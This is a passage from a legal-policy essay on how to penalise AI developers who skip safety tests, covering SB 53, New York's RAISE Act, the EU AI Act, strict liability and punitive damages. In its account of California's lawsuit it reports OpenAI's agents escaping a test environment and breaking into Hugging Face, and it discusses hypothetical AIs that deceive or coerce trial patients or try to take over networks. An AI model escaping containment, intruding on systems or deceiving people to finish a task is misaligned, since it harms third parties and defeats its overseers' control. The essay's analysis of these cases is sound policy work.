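Multiplying the gain to reflect the seriousness of the offence adds far more to the penalty in the main case than in the cheap-test variant, although both expose the public to the same danger. Under the insider-trading formula, for example, the developer pays an extra $600 million in the main case and $600,000 in the variant. The multiplier may make a penalty large enough to deter, but it can't make the penalty match the seriousness of the offence when the gain is a poor guide to it.

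The German rule works unexpectedly well in the cheap-test variant. A one in four chance of paying $10 million costs the developer $2.5 million on average, far more than the $200,000 it would save. In the main case, the fine is very small compared with the gain, so the developer still expects to keep most of its profit. A fixed limit therefore works best for shortcuts that save little, provided legislators set it high enough to deter them.

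Adding the expected harm treats the danger the same way in both cases. If the disaster's $100 billion cost consisted entirely of deaths valued at $9.1 million each, it would represent about 11,000 deaths. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that is about 11 expected deaths, which Viscusi's method would value at the extra $100 million. The EPA similarly adds an amount for the seriousness of a violation, though it doesn't have to estimate the expected harm to do so.

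This combination still fails to deter the main developer, which would pay only $75 million on average. Viscusi recognises that penalties need to be larger when companies can conceal violations. Dividing the $300 million by the one in four chance of a sanction would raise it to $1.2 billion, which is enough to deter the developer but six times what it gained. A retributivist who accepts the $100 million for endangering the public may reasonably object to the added $900 million.

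## What current AI law measures when it sets a sanction

The laws that prosecutors used against Boeing and Volkswagen apply to companies of every kind. Lawmakers have since written rules specifically for AI developers, but as of December 2026 none of the main ones bases the penalty on what the developer gained. California and New York base it on the severity of the violation, and the European Union caps fines at a share of the company's total sales. California is also suing for OpenAI's profits, but under a general law against unfair business practices.

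### Severity in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer can owe a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a safety incident or making certain misleading statements. The amount depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a rival that ran its own tests has no claim under this section.

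The section doesn't define severity. A court could consider how dangerous and how deliberate the violation was, and perhaps how much the developer gained. Danger is the most natural reading, because the California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This reading is closer to von Hirsch's view of seriousness than to Davis's.

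The hypothetical developer would violate SB 53 by skipping the eight weeks of tests if its own framework had promised them. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.5% of the developer's $200 million gain. With a one in four chance of a sanction, the developer would pay at most $250,000 on average and keep $199.75 million. A court would have to find 200 separate violations to take back the gain, and more than 800 to make the shortcut unprofitable on average at those odds. The section also doesn't specify whether skipping 50 tests is one violation or 50.

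In the cheap-test variant, the same cap is just high enough, because any penalty above $800,000 deters the developer. A court that judged severity by danger would have good reason to impose such a penalty.

The penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the $1 million cap is less than 0.2% of what any of them takes in each year. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have capped penalties for the most harmful or dangerous violations at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing power could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

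New York similarly reduced the penalties in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, with the amount again depending on severity. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Even the original $30 million would have been 15% of the hypothetical developer's gain.

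### The Midas Project's allegations

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework OpenAI published in May commits it to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk and placing it in one of three tiers for each. The risks are cyberattacks, biological, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI later released models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing the required assessment for loss of control.

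OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under a separate internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to serious risks. The Midas Project replies that this policy has no assessment for loss of control.

Forlini reports that OpenAI had not assigned tiers for any of the four risks in three releases since May. If a court found that this broke the law, the maximum penalty would be $3 million counting one violation per release, or $12 million counting one per missing tier. Either amount could easily be more than OpenAI gained. If the company did equivalent work but didn't publish the tiers, it saved almost nothing. If it skipped the work, it saved the cost of the assessments, and it gained more only if doing them would have delayed the releases.

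Self-written rules again pose a problem for Davis's theory, because a competitor that never promised to assess loss of control would have little basis to complain of unfairness. The law's best defence is that the public learns nothing about a company's safety from a published promise the company can ignore.

### Turnover in the European Union

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and try to make them fail, so a developer that skipped this work could be fined.

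The table shows how the caps would affect the hypothetical developer, treating euros as dollars and assuming one violation, the maximum penalty and a one-in-four chance of a sanction.

| Rule | Maximum | Average cost | Main case (gain of $200 million) | Cheap-test variant (gain of $200,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | $250,000 | Skips the tests | Runs the test |
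| Later violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | $750,000 | Skips the tests | Runs the test |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $500 million or less | $15 million | $3.75 million | Skips the tests | Runs the test |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $150 million | Skips the tests | Runs the test |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $30 billion | $900 million | $225 million | Runs the tests | Runs the test |

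Only a developer with a turnover above about $26.7 billion could face an EU fine of more than $800 million. For developers with lower turnover, the maximum fine wouldn't deter the shortcut in the main case, though it could still be several times the gain.

Article 101 uses turnover only to limit the fine. To set the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The article does not list the provider's financial benefit from the violation as a factor.

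Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which covers other violations such as using a banned AI system, lets authorities treat money gained or losses avoided as a reason for a larger fine. They also consider the company's size, turnover and market share. Lawmakers therefore recognised that gain could matter, but they didn't list it as a factor in fining the companies that build the largest models. The Commission could perhaps still consider gain as part of a violation's gravity. Considering a violation's duration may also account for gain indirectly, because a developer that sells an untested model for longer will usually earn more from it.

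Turnover is a poor measure of gain. Suppose two developers each gain $200 million from the same shortcut, but one has a turnover of $2 billion and the other $40 billion. Under a cap of 3% of turnover, the smaller company's fine can't exceed $60 million, while the larger one's can reach $1.2 billion. Davis would give both the same maximum because they took the same advantage. The usual reason for a turnover cap is that a large company might not notice a fine that would ruin a small one. That may make sense for deterrence, but a company of any size that cares only about expected profit will compare the fine with its gain.

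The Commission gained the power to fine these providers on August 2, 2026, and doesn't appear to have fined any by early December. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents (AI systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, perhaps because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market and some of the agents used models still being tested.

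### Profits in California's case against OpenAI

One of those incidents led to the clearest demand so far for an AI developer's profits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

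In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that its statements about its safeguards misled customers and the public.

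California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also protects consumers, so Bonta doesn't have to show that OpenAI harmed a competitor. His public-nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI's unsafe experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

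The July attack seems to have done limited damage. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications. A sanction based only on that damage might be small, even if the experiments created a serious risk.

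Bonta has asked the court for several remedies, each with a different measure:

| Remedy | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant |
| Restitution | Money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained |
| Disgorgement | Profits from the alleged violations |
| Orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance | What OpenAI must change to make its testing safe |

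The penalties could be tiny. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, of which it had publicly disclosed 27. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

How the court would count violations is unsettled. It might find that some incidents broke no law, or it might count each misleading statement about safety rather than each incident. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack as a separate violation would give $3.5 million for that attack alone. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of violations because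 the company had distributed so many misleading communications.

It would take 80,000 violations at $2,500 each to equal the hypothetical developer's $200 million gain. The total penalty can therefore be trivial or enormous depending on what the court counts as a violation, and neither the gain nor the harm determines that count.

The demand that a company give up its profits could matter far more. California's *Government Code section 12527.6* lets a court order this remedy, called disgorgement, when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law. When the California Attorney General's Office proposed this power, it argued in *Attorney General Bonta, Assemblymember Maienschein Announce Bill to Compensate Victims* that violators' gains, rather than taxes or fees on businesses that obey the law, should pay for restitution to victims.

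The money goes into a state fund for victims of consumer fraud. The attorney general can use it to pay people who won restitution in other cases but never received it, for example because the company that cheated them went bankrupt. In California, OpenAI's profits could therefore go to people who never used its products. This avoids the question that *Sripetch* left open about profits that regulators can't feasibly return to investors.

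The court doesn't have to order disgorgement, but if it does, it must take any penalties and restitution into account when setting the amount. Suppose it orders the hypothetical developer to pay $20 million in penalties and $30 million in restitution. The statute allows the court to subtract both from the $200 million gain, in which case the developer pays $150 million in disgorgement and breaks even, so the penalties no longer punish it. The statute also allows the court to order disgorgement of the full gain, in which case the developer pays $250 million in total and is $50 million worse off.

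If Bonta proves his case, the court will have to decide what OpenAI gained. The experimental models weren't on sale, so their tests brought in no revenue directly. Any profit would come from spending less on security and monitoring, or from finishing later models sooner. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September, saying it would resume once it had additional safeguards. The length of that pause might help a court estimate how much time OpenAI had saved by not adding the safeguards earlier, though with better planning it might have added them without pausing.

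Bonta's description of the case suits a gain-based sanction. In a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety". But a motive to grow faster doesn't establish how much faster the company grew.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that California's suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the company's published reports on the incident and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office on industry safety standards.

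If rivals ran equally unsafe tests, Pusateri's point weakens any complaint of unfairness to them. It is much less effective against the nuisance claim, which concerns the danger to the public, and it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

### Why the nonprofits seek only an injunction

Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but the title of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* refers only to an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing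 or deploying new models.

The plaintiffs argue that five practices are unlawful. Two concern development: letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly, and trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three are deploying AI that could cause a catastrophe, AI that breaks into other people's computers, and AI that its developer may lose control of. The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the claims by November 13 and no defendant had filed a response.

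The Unfair Competition Law is useful to the nonprofits because it lets them ask a court to stop a practice before a disaster happens. An ordinary claim for compensation would require a loss, and most of the harm they fear has not happened yet. But private plaintiffs must still show that they have already lost some money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

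A private plaintiff that meets this requirement still can't collect civil penalties, which only public prosecutors can recover. It can ask for restitution, but only of money or property in which it has an interest. The nonprofits' diverted staff time didn't become the developers' property, so there may be nothing to return.

They can't demand the developers' profits either. The disgorgement bill gave that remedy to the attorney general, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained. The California Supreme Court refused it to a private plaintiff in 2003, in a case much like a dispute between AI rivals. Korea Supply Company stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million if its client won a contract to sell radar equipment to South Korea. A competitor won instead, allegedly through bribes and sexual favours. The court held that the company couldn't use the Unfair Competition Law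 to recover the competitor's profits, because the money had never belonged to Korea Supply.

By the same reasoning, a developer that ran its tests couldn't use this law to collect the profits of one that skipped them. This limit is surprising in a law about unfair competition, and it leaves the rivals in the main case with no obvious remedy under the statute for their $120 million loss.

A court can issue an injunction without calculating the gain or the harm, but the injunction may cost the defendants much more than a fine would. Stopping one developer for eight weeks would take away its head start, while stopping five indefinitely could cost them billions of dollars, whether or not each had taken a safety shortcut. The nonprofits would reply that they are trying to prevent a catastrophe rather than give each company what it deserves.

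Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, made a narrower request in September, when it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November.

### Proposals to make developers pay for harm

In autumn 2026, US politicians and lawyers also considered making it easier for people to recover their losses from AI developers. One proposal was strict liability for harm, which Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for injuries it causes, even if the owner was careful.

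At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He said prosecutors can have trouble using hacking laws against developers because legislators wrote those laws with human offenders in mind, and they may require intent. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, preferred a rule based on fault. His bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to either. Hawley introduced the bill with Senator Chris Murphy, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

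A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A third party could be a company that an AI agent hacked but that was never the developer's customer. On the same day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

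Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but their losses would still determine the amount. If victims of the hypothetical disaster could prove carelessness only a quarter of the time, the shortcut would add $25 million to the developer's expected costs. If strict liability let them recover every time, and the developer could pay, the shortcut would add the full $100 million.

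That change wouldn't alter the decision in either of the invented cases with a risk of disaster. The developer in the main case would still skip the tests to gain $200 million, and the developer in the cheap-test variant would run the test even without the change, to avoid a $25 million expected cost. Strict liability would change the decision of a developer whose gain lay between $25 million and $100 million.

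Strict liability also treats careful and careless developers alike once a disaster happens. A developer that had run every test would owe the same $100 billion as one that had skipped them, although testing would have made the disaster less likely. Strict liability therefore puts a price on danger rather than punishing developers for taking an unfair advantage. Hawley's recklessness rule would distinguish between the two developers, but victims would have to prove what each one knew.

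One of Kahn's objections to strict liability is that it might not work, and the incentive problem above is one way it could fail. Another is that it might reduce the development of open-source AI. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't monitor how people use it or easily charge them for the risk, so it may decide not to release the model.

A less obvious objection to strict liability is that it might lead AI companies to move into their customers' businesses. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company that gives tax advice. If the developer has to pay for bad advice anyway, it might prefer to run the service itself, to control how the model works and keep the profits. That could leave fewer independent companies using AI models to compete with the developers.

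The cost to victims is also uncertain if a disaster is too large for the developer or its insurers to pay for. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Legal scholars have proposed punitive damages for such uninsurable risks.

Some Republicans object to any new AI rules because they fear falling behind China. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that the United States must keep innovating for this reason. But people who oppose new safety rules don't always oppose lawsuits. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland expected disputes over who would pay.

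The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing bills that would require independent tests of advanced models, among other measures. Unlike SB 53, such a law could hold every developer to the same standard.

Congress could also remove some existing penalties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. That could end the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California's claim to OpenAI's profits might survive, depending on the bill's wording, because the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business in the state.

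## Where the measure fails when harm is diffuse

SB 53 sets penalties by severity, but a court can struggle to judge how severe a violation was if nobody can prove a loss. The losses may be too small to pursue, nobody may know which developer caused them, or they may not have happened yet. A regulator can still try to measure what the developer gained, but a shortcut that saves almost nothing can endanger millions of people.

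### Small losses, untraceable losses and raised risk

Suppose an AI assistant sometimes renews subscriptions that its users asked it to cancel, and the developer skipped tests that would have caught the fault. Fifty million users lose $2 each, as in the thin-loss variant. The developer's records might show exactly who lost what, but hardly any users would sue over $2.

Other losses are large enough to sue over but impossible to trace to a particular AI model. A fraudster who imitates a woman's voice to empty her father's bank account might have used any of six models, and the recording may not show which. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that people will be able to trace many AI harms to a specific system, unlike the effects of greenhouse gases. That seems right for an agent that breaks into a company's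 network, since both sides usually keep logs, but it is less convincing for a forged voice or a page of text.

A shortcut can also cause harm by influencing other companies' decisions. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil describes how one lab's actions could lead its competitors to move faster and take less care. He thinks holding the first lab liable for harm from the resulting race would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

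In the main case and the cheap-test variant, the harm is an increased risk. The nonprofits suing five AI companies are also trying to prevent harm that has mostly not happened. Their complaint in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC* cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Even if he is right, his estimate is for AI as a whole, so a court can't determine from it how much danger one developer added by skipping one set of tests.

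### A sanction without a victim

The gain measure works best when the harm is real but spread too thinly for most people to claim compensation. In the thin-loss variant, full compensation would take 50 million payments of $2. If only 4% of users filed a claim, the developer would pay them $4 million and keep $196 million of its $200 million gain. A regulator could instead calculate the gain from the developer's accounts, without finding any users. It could then charge $800 million to allow for the one in four chance of a sanction, so that the shortcut would make no profit on average.

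The measure also avoids a difficult question about causation. Suppose six developers each save $5 million by skipping a fraud test, and criminals use their models to steal $60 million. If any one developer had run the test, the criminals would have switched to the other five models and stolen just as much. A court might therefore conclude that no single developer's shortcut added to the losses. A gain-based sanction would still take $5 million from each developer.

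Courts have found ways around this problem without using the gain. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over harm from DES, a drug her mother had taken and many companies had sold in identical form. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, even though she couldn't show which one had made the pills. Those shares measured how much of the harm each company had probably caused, so liability didn't depend on profits. The method suits identical pills better than AI models, because a model with a small market share might be the one that most fraudsters prefer.

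A sanction set without regard to victims doesn't vary with how much they lost. If each user in the thin-loss variant had lost $20 instead of $2, the total loss would be $1 billion, but the gain would still be $200 million.

### When a cheap test prevents a grave danger

The mismatch is worst in the cheap-test variant, where an $800,000 sanction removes the profit but is less than 1% of the $100 million of expected harm. That sanction may still deter the developer, but it makes a grave danger look trivial.

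Filing a safety report a month late would bring a sanction ten times as large if the delay were worth $2 million. A company that assigns its compliance staff according to the size of the possible penalty would therefore give the report priority over the test. A judge later sentencing the developer for a second offence would see only a minor first offence on its record.

Davis's best reply is that his seven-step method ranks offences by what rational people fear, not by what the offender gained. The public faces the same 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster whether the skipped test would have cost $200,000 or $20 million, so both shortcuts would have the same rank and maximum penalty. A shortcut that leads to a late report would rank far below one that could lead to a disaster.

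This works only if a rational person fears the untested model more than the late report, and diffuse harm makes that harder to establish. Suppose the risk falls equally on 300 million people, so that each person's share of the expected harm is about 33 cents. If all of that harm were deaths, valued at Viscusi's figure, each person would face roughly a 1-in-27-million chance of dying. Anyone thinking only of himself would rather take that risk than have his wallet stolen, or even lose $2, so releasing the untested model would rank below petty theft.

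The standard-of-living test in von Hirsch's *Proportionality in the Philosophy of Punishment* has the same difficulty if a court applies it person by person, because losing $2 hardly affects anyone's standard of living.

Davis can reply, as he did for tax evasion, that people also suffer from a crime when it harms others they care about. A rational person who cares about other people would therefore consider the whole $100 million, not just her own share. This is a good answer, but she must then add up small losses and remote risks across millions of people before she can decide what to fear. A regulator would need the same totals to estimate the expected harm.

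She also has to know how much of each offense she is comparing. Dolinko raised this problem for crimes without an ordinary victim, such as gambling and prostitution. If people rank them by asking which kind of society they would rather live in, they have to decide how much gambling equals a given amount of prostitution. Deciding how many robberies equal one untested release is no easier.

Stichter's position avoids the difficulty by basing the penalty on the danger that led legislators to require the test, but then the unfair advantage no longer sets the amount.

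### Mistakes that earn nothing

A developer can endanger people without gaining anything. Suppose it spends the full $20 million on all eight weeks of tests, but an engineer runs them on last year's model by mistake. The company then releases the new model on schedule and exposes the public to the same risk as if it had done no testing. Its gain is zero, so a penalty calculated by dividing that gain by the chance of detection would also be zero.

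A determined regulator could look for a hidden saving. Another engineer might have noticed the mistake in a day, at a cost of $1,000, so the company would have gained $1,000 by omitting that check. Dividing this gain by the one in four chance of a sanction would give a penalty of $4,000. That might be enough to persuade a company to pay for the check, but it is very small compared with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster.

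The distinction could matter to the allegation in *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of its agents' escape. Ignoring a warning may save a company the time an investigation would take, but failing to notice one may save it nothing.

Davis would again say that actual gain is the wrong measure. A licence for honest mistakes would still sell for a small price, so he can justify punishing a careless developer, though less than one that skipped its tests on purpose.

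That is a reasonable way to compare two companies that endanger the public equally, but it is less helpful for comparing different kinds of mistakes. If a developer expects to mishandle a test for offensive jokes as rarely as a test for help with biological weapons, it might bid the same small amount for a licence to make either mistake. Davis would reply that society would offer fewer licences for the more dangerous mistake. His answer depends on someone being able to say how many licences there should be.

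### How many untested releases to allow

People have long experience of robbery, so they can judge how much of it their society can live with. They have no such experience of AI disasters. Suppose society will accept a total of up to $300 million in expected harm from untested releases, and the same five developers bid for the licences. They would pay at most $200 million, $150 million, $90 million, $60 million and $30 million.

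| Chance that one untested release causes the disaster | Expected harm per release | Licences offered | Price of a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $50 million | 6 | Nothing, because there are more licences than bidders |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 3 | $60 million |
| 1 in 500 | $200 million | 1 | $150 million |
| 1 in 300 | $333 million | None | There is no price |

The most pessimistic estimate in the table is less than seven times the most optimistic one, but that difference is enough to move the price from zero to $150 million and then to eliminate the market. Experts could easily disagree by more than that about a new model.

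When there are no licences, the auction produces no price, rather than an infinitely high one, so it can't rank the offence. This is most likely to happen with the most serious risks. A society might tolerate some burglaries each year, but it is hard to imagine a government selling even one licence to risk human extinction.

Davis could reply that no society has zero tolerance for a crime. In his 1993 article, he said that society would presumably set the supply of licences by how much it wants to spend on prevention. Nobody would spend the entire national budget on preventing murder, so every society accepts some murders in this sense. A legislature that funds only enough inspectors to catch a quarter of safety shortcuts has apparently accepted the rest.

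The reply works for murder because legislators know roughly what happens when they hire more police. But a legislature can't know what danger it has accepted if it doesn't know whether an untested release carries a 1-in-300 or a 1-in-2,000 chance of disaster, and its budget for inspectors may only show that it hasn't thought about the question yet.

Davis could also abandon the auction for such offences and use the seven steps alone. If people fear an AI catastrophe more than anything else, causing one deliberately would rank first and deserve the most severe humane penalty. But skipping a test only makes a catastrophe more likely, and how much a rational person fears that depends on the size of the increase. Without knowing the increase, it is still hard to compare the shortcut with a robbery. Comparing shortcuts with each other is easier, because people can often agree that skipping every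 test for biological weapons is worse than skipping half of them, even if they can't estimate the risk of either.

### Who receives the money

Suppose a court makes the developer in the main case pay $200 million to the treasury. This takes away its whole gain and puts it back where it would have been if it had run the tests. But its rivals are still $120 million worse off, so relative to them the developer is $120 million better off than it would have been. Nobody has compensated the people it endangered.

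Davis could reasonably answer that fair play concerns only what the offender owes society. A burglar's prison sentence doesn't compensate the householder either, so the householder has to sue for damages.

Lawyers face the opposite problem with punitive damages, which usually go to the person who sued. Encarnacion (2022), in *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages*, points out that courts justify them as punishment and deterrence. Both aims concern only the wrongdoer, so they can't explain why a victim should receive the money instead of the state. He explains it with an ideal of resilience, which encourages victims to emerge better off than before the wrong. The ideal is easier to apply to one injured person than to 50 million people who each lost $2.

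Davis's answer relies on a separate system to compensate victims. The householder can sue the burglar, but the users who lost $2 won't sue, the victims of fraud don't know whom to sue, and people exposed to a risk may have no loss to sue over. In the last three cases, a sanction paid to the treasury may be all the developer ever pays.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which courts could not feasibly compensate the victims. In an essay for Noema, he explains that once the damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets any worse.

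His solution is to charge developers for that danger earlier, when their models cause smaller harms that courts can handle. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some people into taking part, and some of them become ill. They sue and win compensation, and the court adds punitive damages because a system that deceives people to complete its task might have caused much greater harm.

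Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

punitive award = uninsurable expected harm × (plaintiff's loss ÷ total expected ordinary loss) × relative elasticity.

The uninsurable expected harm is the average loss from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Ordinary losses are those that courts can compensate. The elasticity measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also prevent the disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. The formula compares the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury with the average for all the ordinary injuries. The elasticity would probably be high for deceiving patients and low for a mistake in a tax form.

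In the main case, suppose nobody could collect anything after the disaster, so the uninsurable expected harm is $100 million. Suppose also that the untested model has an even chance of causing $20 million of ordinary losses, so the expected ordinary loss is $10 million. If the losses occur, a victim who lost $1 million has lost a tenth of that expected total. With an average elasticity, the victim therefore receives a tenth of the $100 million, or $10 million, in punitive damages. All the victims together receive $200 million. Since this happens half the time, the developer pays $100 million on average, which equals the uninsurable expected harm.

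Weil also suggests that courts could estimate the total ordinary loss from the harm the system has actually done. That would be simpler, but the actual loss is $20 million, so the same victim would receive only $5 million. The developer would pay $100 million half the time, or $50 million on average, and escape half the cost of the danger. To avoid this, a court would have to estimate the expected loss as it stood before the release.

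The uninsurable harm is much harder to estimate. Weil proposes using evaluations to study each way a model might cause a catastrophe. If a model has a 2% chance of being able to take over a certain computer network, and a 5% chance of trying if it can, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000. Adding up such estimates gives a minimum, because evaluators will have missed some possibilities. They also have to ignore what they learned from the injury, since the developer didn't know about it when it released the model. A developer that skipped its evaluations would never have created some of the best evidence, so somebody else would need access to the model to run those evaluations.

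Even if everything works, the main developer would pay $110 million on average, including $10 million in ordinary compensation. It would still skip the tests, because doing so gains it $200 million, just as it would under ordinary compensation alone. In the cheap-test variant, $110 million would be more than enough to deter it.

American law would have to change before courts could use the formula. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a risk that never materialised. A developer that knowingly skipped its tests might count as reckless, but the lack of precedent would still protect it. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation than through the courts.

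Weil also accepts that his proposal won't work well if disasters come without warning. A model that can design a dangerous virus might harm nobody until someone uses it that way, so there would be no earlier plaintiffs. Developers could make the problem worse by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's elasticity term reduces the reward for doing this, provided juries can estimate the elasticity.

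Partly for these reasons, Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and to carry more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would want to see the test results before selling a policy, whether or not anything had gone wrong. In a talk at Harvard College in February 2026, he was still recommending punitive damages, insurance and strict liability together (Harvard College, 2026).

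A retributivist would probably find the insurance easier to accept than the punitive damages. If two developers skipped the same tests and created the same danger, only the one whose model happened to injure a patient would pay the damages.

### Damages for society and orders to remove the danger

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has a proposal that suits small losses better. Her *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003) argues that part of what courts call punitive damages compensates people who aren't in the courtroom. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, she separates "anti-social penalties", which punish, from "societal damages", which pay for social harms that ordinary compensation misses. Her societal damages cover both specific harms to absent victims and diffuse harms.

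In the thin-loss variant, one user could sue and receive $2, and the court could order the developer to pay the other $99,999,998 into a fund for everybody else. Sharkey (2021), in *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages*, describes funds that legislatures, courts or the parties to a settlement could set up for such payments. The court would still have to decide on any penalty separately, and Davis's theory could help with that. It would no longer matter that his theory provides no remedy for the users.

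The main legal obstacle to Sharkey's proposal is *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), in which the U.S. Supreme Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. One argument for this limit is that punishment for a wrong to the public belongs in a criminal court, where the defendant has more protection. Calling the payment compensation may avoid that objection, but the court would then need evidence of what the absent users had lost. The proposal also does less for people exposed to a risk that never materialised, because a fund can't reimburse them for harm that didn't occur.

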